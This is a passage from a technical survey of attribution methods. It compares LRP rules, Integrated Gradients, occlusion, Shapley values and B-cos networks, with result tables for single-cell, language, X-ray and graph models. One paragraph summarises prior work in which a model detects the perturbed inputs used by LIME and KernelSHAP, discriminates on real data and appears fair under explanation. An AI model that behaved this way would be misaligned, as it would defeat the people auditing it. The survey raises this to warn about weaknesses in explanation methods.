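### Choosing rules by a faithfulness test

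Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, had to choose rules for several unfamiliar transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. One family, Cell2Sentence, lists a cell's genes in order of activity and feeds the list to a language model, a version of either Pythia or Gemma 2. The other, scGPT, gives each gene a token that combines its name with its measured value. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each model to identify the type of cell, then explained the classifier's output.

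They compared the methods by the area between the two deletion curves, where higher is better:

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma 2 2B | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights detached | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
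| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They ended up with a different combination of rules for each architecture:

| Rule | Pythia | Gemma 2 | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation multiplier detached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity rule from MambaLRP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epsilon rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal division at gates | No | Yes | No |
| Attention | AttnLRP | Weights detached | AttnLRP |

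Some of these differences follow from the designs. Gemma 2 has gated feed-forward layers and Pythia doesn't, so only Gemma needs a rule for gates. The attention rule, however, was chosen for each model because it scored higher, by 7% on Pythia, 4% on scGPT and 15% on Gemma, with no error margins given. The Gemma result differs from the one for Llama, where AttnLRP did better even though Llama also has gated layers. Resemblance to a known architecture is therefore an unreliable guide to the right rules.

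Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same deletion test to choose LRP over the other methods and then to choose its rules. This is circular in two ways. The best of several rule sets will tend to look better than it is, because part of its lead comes from chance. LRP was also tested in more than one version, while the table includes only one version of Integrated Gradients. These problems can't explain LRP's lead on Gemma and scGPT, where even its weaker version is far ahead. On Pythia, though, the weaker version leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.038.

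Even unlimited data would not fix the other problem. If masking genes makes a model behave strangely, rules that predict the strange behaviour will score best on the test, and they will score best again when the test is repeated. A better procedure is to choose the rules on one set of inputs with one replacement value, then judge them on new inputs with a different test. The competing methods should get the same number of tuning attempts.

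The single-cell study includes some more independent checks, on a model that joins scGPT to a second network, STATE, to predict how cells respond when a gene is altered. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with the detached one in STATE barely changed the ranking of genes, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of computing relevance. But STATE had only two transformer layers, and the report of this check doesn't mention changing the rules in scGPT's twelve. In another check, the researchers removed the input identifying the altered gene. The resulting changes in the output agreed well with that input's relevance, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.814.

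They also trained this model on synthetic data, where they knew which of 128 genes regulated which others. In a test that used only part of this knowledge, relevance found the known targets more often than it found randomly chosen genes. But it matched the true network no better than it matched random networks in which each gene kept its number of connections. Relevance had picked out genes that respond strongly, but it did not distinguish those that the altered gene regulated directly. If they had compared the targets only with randomly chosen genes, the map would have looked like evidence of a regulatory mechanism.

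### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026. Four items specify what the scores refer to: the model and output, the definition of a feature and any processing of the map, the baseline, and what it means to remove a feature. Three cover the path or sampling strategy, the mathematical requirements the method meets, and the approximation error. The last three are a randomisation check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that may apply.

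The items as worded don't ask for propagation rules, although the survey counts the conservation rule among the five choices that define an attribution method. For the imagined decoder, a report should therefore also include:

- the rule and its settings for every operation, including any that used the ordinary gradient
- any rewriting of the network before the explanation
- every rule set tried, with the test and inputs used to choose among them
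- the relevance that biases and softmax absorbed
- a statement that the map treats the choice of experts as fixed.

Evidence that an LRP map is trustworthy has to cover the specific rule used to make it. One of the survey's tables records LRP as passing the randomisation check, but the table that lists the evidence refers only to the epsilon rule, so that evidence doesn't support a map made with the z+ rule.

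### Methods that need no propagation rules

If a map fails these checks and no rule repairs it, other methods can work on the same model. They still need choices, such as a baseline or a way of removing words, but someone can state these without a rule for each layer. The main price is computing time. For the 500-token prompt, typical settings would require:

| Method | Model runs | What it needs |
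|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | A rule for every operation |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | A baseline and meaningful gradients on the way to it |
| Occlusion, one token at a time | 501 forward | A replacement value |
| Shapley sampling, 100 orderings | About 50,000 forward | A replacement value and enough samples |
| Exact Shapley values for 10 passages | 1,024 forward | A replacement value and a division into passages |

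Integrated Gradients is the closest substitute for a backward pass, and it gives the same map however a programmer writes the network. It also handles saturation, where a feature matters but the output barely responds to small changes in it. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$ the gradient is only 0.034, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the full change of 0.993 to the feature.

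However, the choice of baseline can determine the result, as it does in DeepLIFT's rule for products. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input 0.5, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to $x_2$. Both maps are correct, but each explains the change from a different baseline. For text, the points between the baseline and the prompt are also mixtures of word vectors that match no actual words. This may partly explain the method's uneven record against adapted rules. It nearly matched LRP on Pythia, did worse than random on scGPT, and scored less than half as high as AttnLRP on Llama 2.

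Occlusion removes one feature or patch at a time and reruns the model, so its scores include changes in attention and in the choice of experts. But like any leave-one-out method, it misses evidence that appears twice, because removing one copy leaves the other in place. Shapley values do count such evidence. If either of two words is enough for an output of 1, each word gets 0.5. However, Shapley values need far more runs, and their better theoretical basis doesn't guarantee better results. KernelSHAP, which estimates them, scored lower than AttnLRP on the vision transformer ViT-B-16.

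Both methods depend on the model's behaviour on unnatural inputs, and someone can exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate on real data but look fair under LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered inputs. The deceptive model detects such inputs and behaves differently on them.

For the imagined decoder, grouping the prompt into ten passages is often the best compromise. Computing exact Shapley values then takes 1,024 runs, which is practical for an important decision, and the values include the effect of switching experts. They can't show which individual words or internal units mattered, so LRP is still better for those questions and for explaining thousands of prompts.

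### Networks built to be explained

Another option is to change the network instead of the explanation method. B-cos networks replace each linear layer, including its bias, with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}\, \hat{w}^\top x,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. If $B = 1$, the layer is linear. If $B$ is larger, the layer responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to match patterns that matter for the task. The whole network can then be written as $W(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Multiplying each entry of the matrix by its input value gives scores that add up to the output exactly.

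Such exactness doesn't settle which map is right. For $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$, $x = (2, 1)$ and $B = 2$, the output is 1.79:

| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in B-cos map | 1.07 | 0.72 | 1.79 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.72 | 1.07 | 1.79 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.15 | 1.07 | 2.22 |

The built-in map holds $W(x)$ fixed, which is the same as detaching the cosine. Gradient × Input also includes the effect of changes in the cosine. Attributions from both methods sum to the output, but they rank the inputs in opposite orders. In a transformer, $W(x)$ also contains the attention weights, so the built-in map, like CP-LRP, leaves out how those weights depend on the input.

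In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two similar language models to this design and trained them to classify texts. They measured the average drop in predicted probability after masking the top-ranked words, so a larger drop is better. DecompX is a decomposition method for transformers.

| Model and method | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
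| BERT, Gradient × Input | 15.28 | 18.29 | 19.16 |
| BERT, Shapley sampling | 43.96 | 58.29 | 44.86 |
| BERT, DecompX | 52.16 | 57.94 | 44.86 |
| B-cos BERT, Gradient × Input | 26.89 | 61.74 | 44.93 |
| B-cos BERT, Shapley sampling | 15.90 | 35.95 | 39.60 |
| B-cos BERT, LIME | 57.99 | 70.05 | 40.84 |
| B-cos BERT, built-in map | 64.22 | 75.33 | 59.66 |

The built-in map beats the best method on ordinary BERT by an average of 14.6 points. But this compares explanations of two different models, and B-cos BERT may simply react more strongly to masking. The average lead over the best other method on B-cos BERT itself is about 9 points. Wang and colleagues call their explanations consistently more faithful. The one exception is film reviews in a test that joined texts from different classes, where Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT scored 71.29 and the built-in map scored 70.27. They didn't compare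 the built-in map with CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so it is unclear whether retraining the network works better than adapting the rules.

Once the model has been converted, its built-in map is quick to compute. Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT took about 465 times as long, and DecompX nearly 10 times. Conversion takes training time and reduced accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on film reviews and by about 1 point or less on the other tasks. It can also make the model rely more on misleading cues. In the hate-speech data, 49% of test examples containing the word "black" had a positive label. Ordinary BERT labeled 53% of these examples positive, compared with 57% for B-cos BERT at the recommended $B = 1.5$ and 74% at $B = 2.5$.

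Results for images are mixed. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) compares maps with regions marked on X-rays. In one set of results, the built-in map's overlap with these regions was 1.6%, compared with 15.6% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. A version designed to reduce artefacts raised the overlap to 4.6%, and it scored 16.2 on a separate precision measure, compared with 14.1 for Grad-CAM. The low overlap doesn't prove that the built-in maps are unfaithful, because a fine-grained map may cover little of a marked region even if the network used the highlighted pixels.

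For graphs, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) combine B-cos layers with plain sums over each node's neighbours in *B-cos GNNs*. They report slightly lower accuracy, but better agreement with known explanatory parts of graphs than Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer, which searches for a small explanatory subgraph. They didn't compare their method with GNN-LRP. Their scores belong to the nodes' initial features, so they can still omit a node's role as a link. For example, the three-node chain A–B–C is a B-cos network if the weights are 1, and its built-in scores match LRP's, which leave out B's role in connecting A to C.

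A more basic difficulty is that the converted network is a different model and may reach its answers in other ways, so its map may not explain the model already in use. Wang and colleagues tested only encoder models that classify texts, so their results don't cover a decoder with experts. A B-cos version of the imagined decoder would still choose experts for each token. Its matrix $W(x)$ would include only the experts that ran, and the built-in map would not explain why the router chose them.
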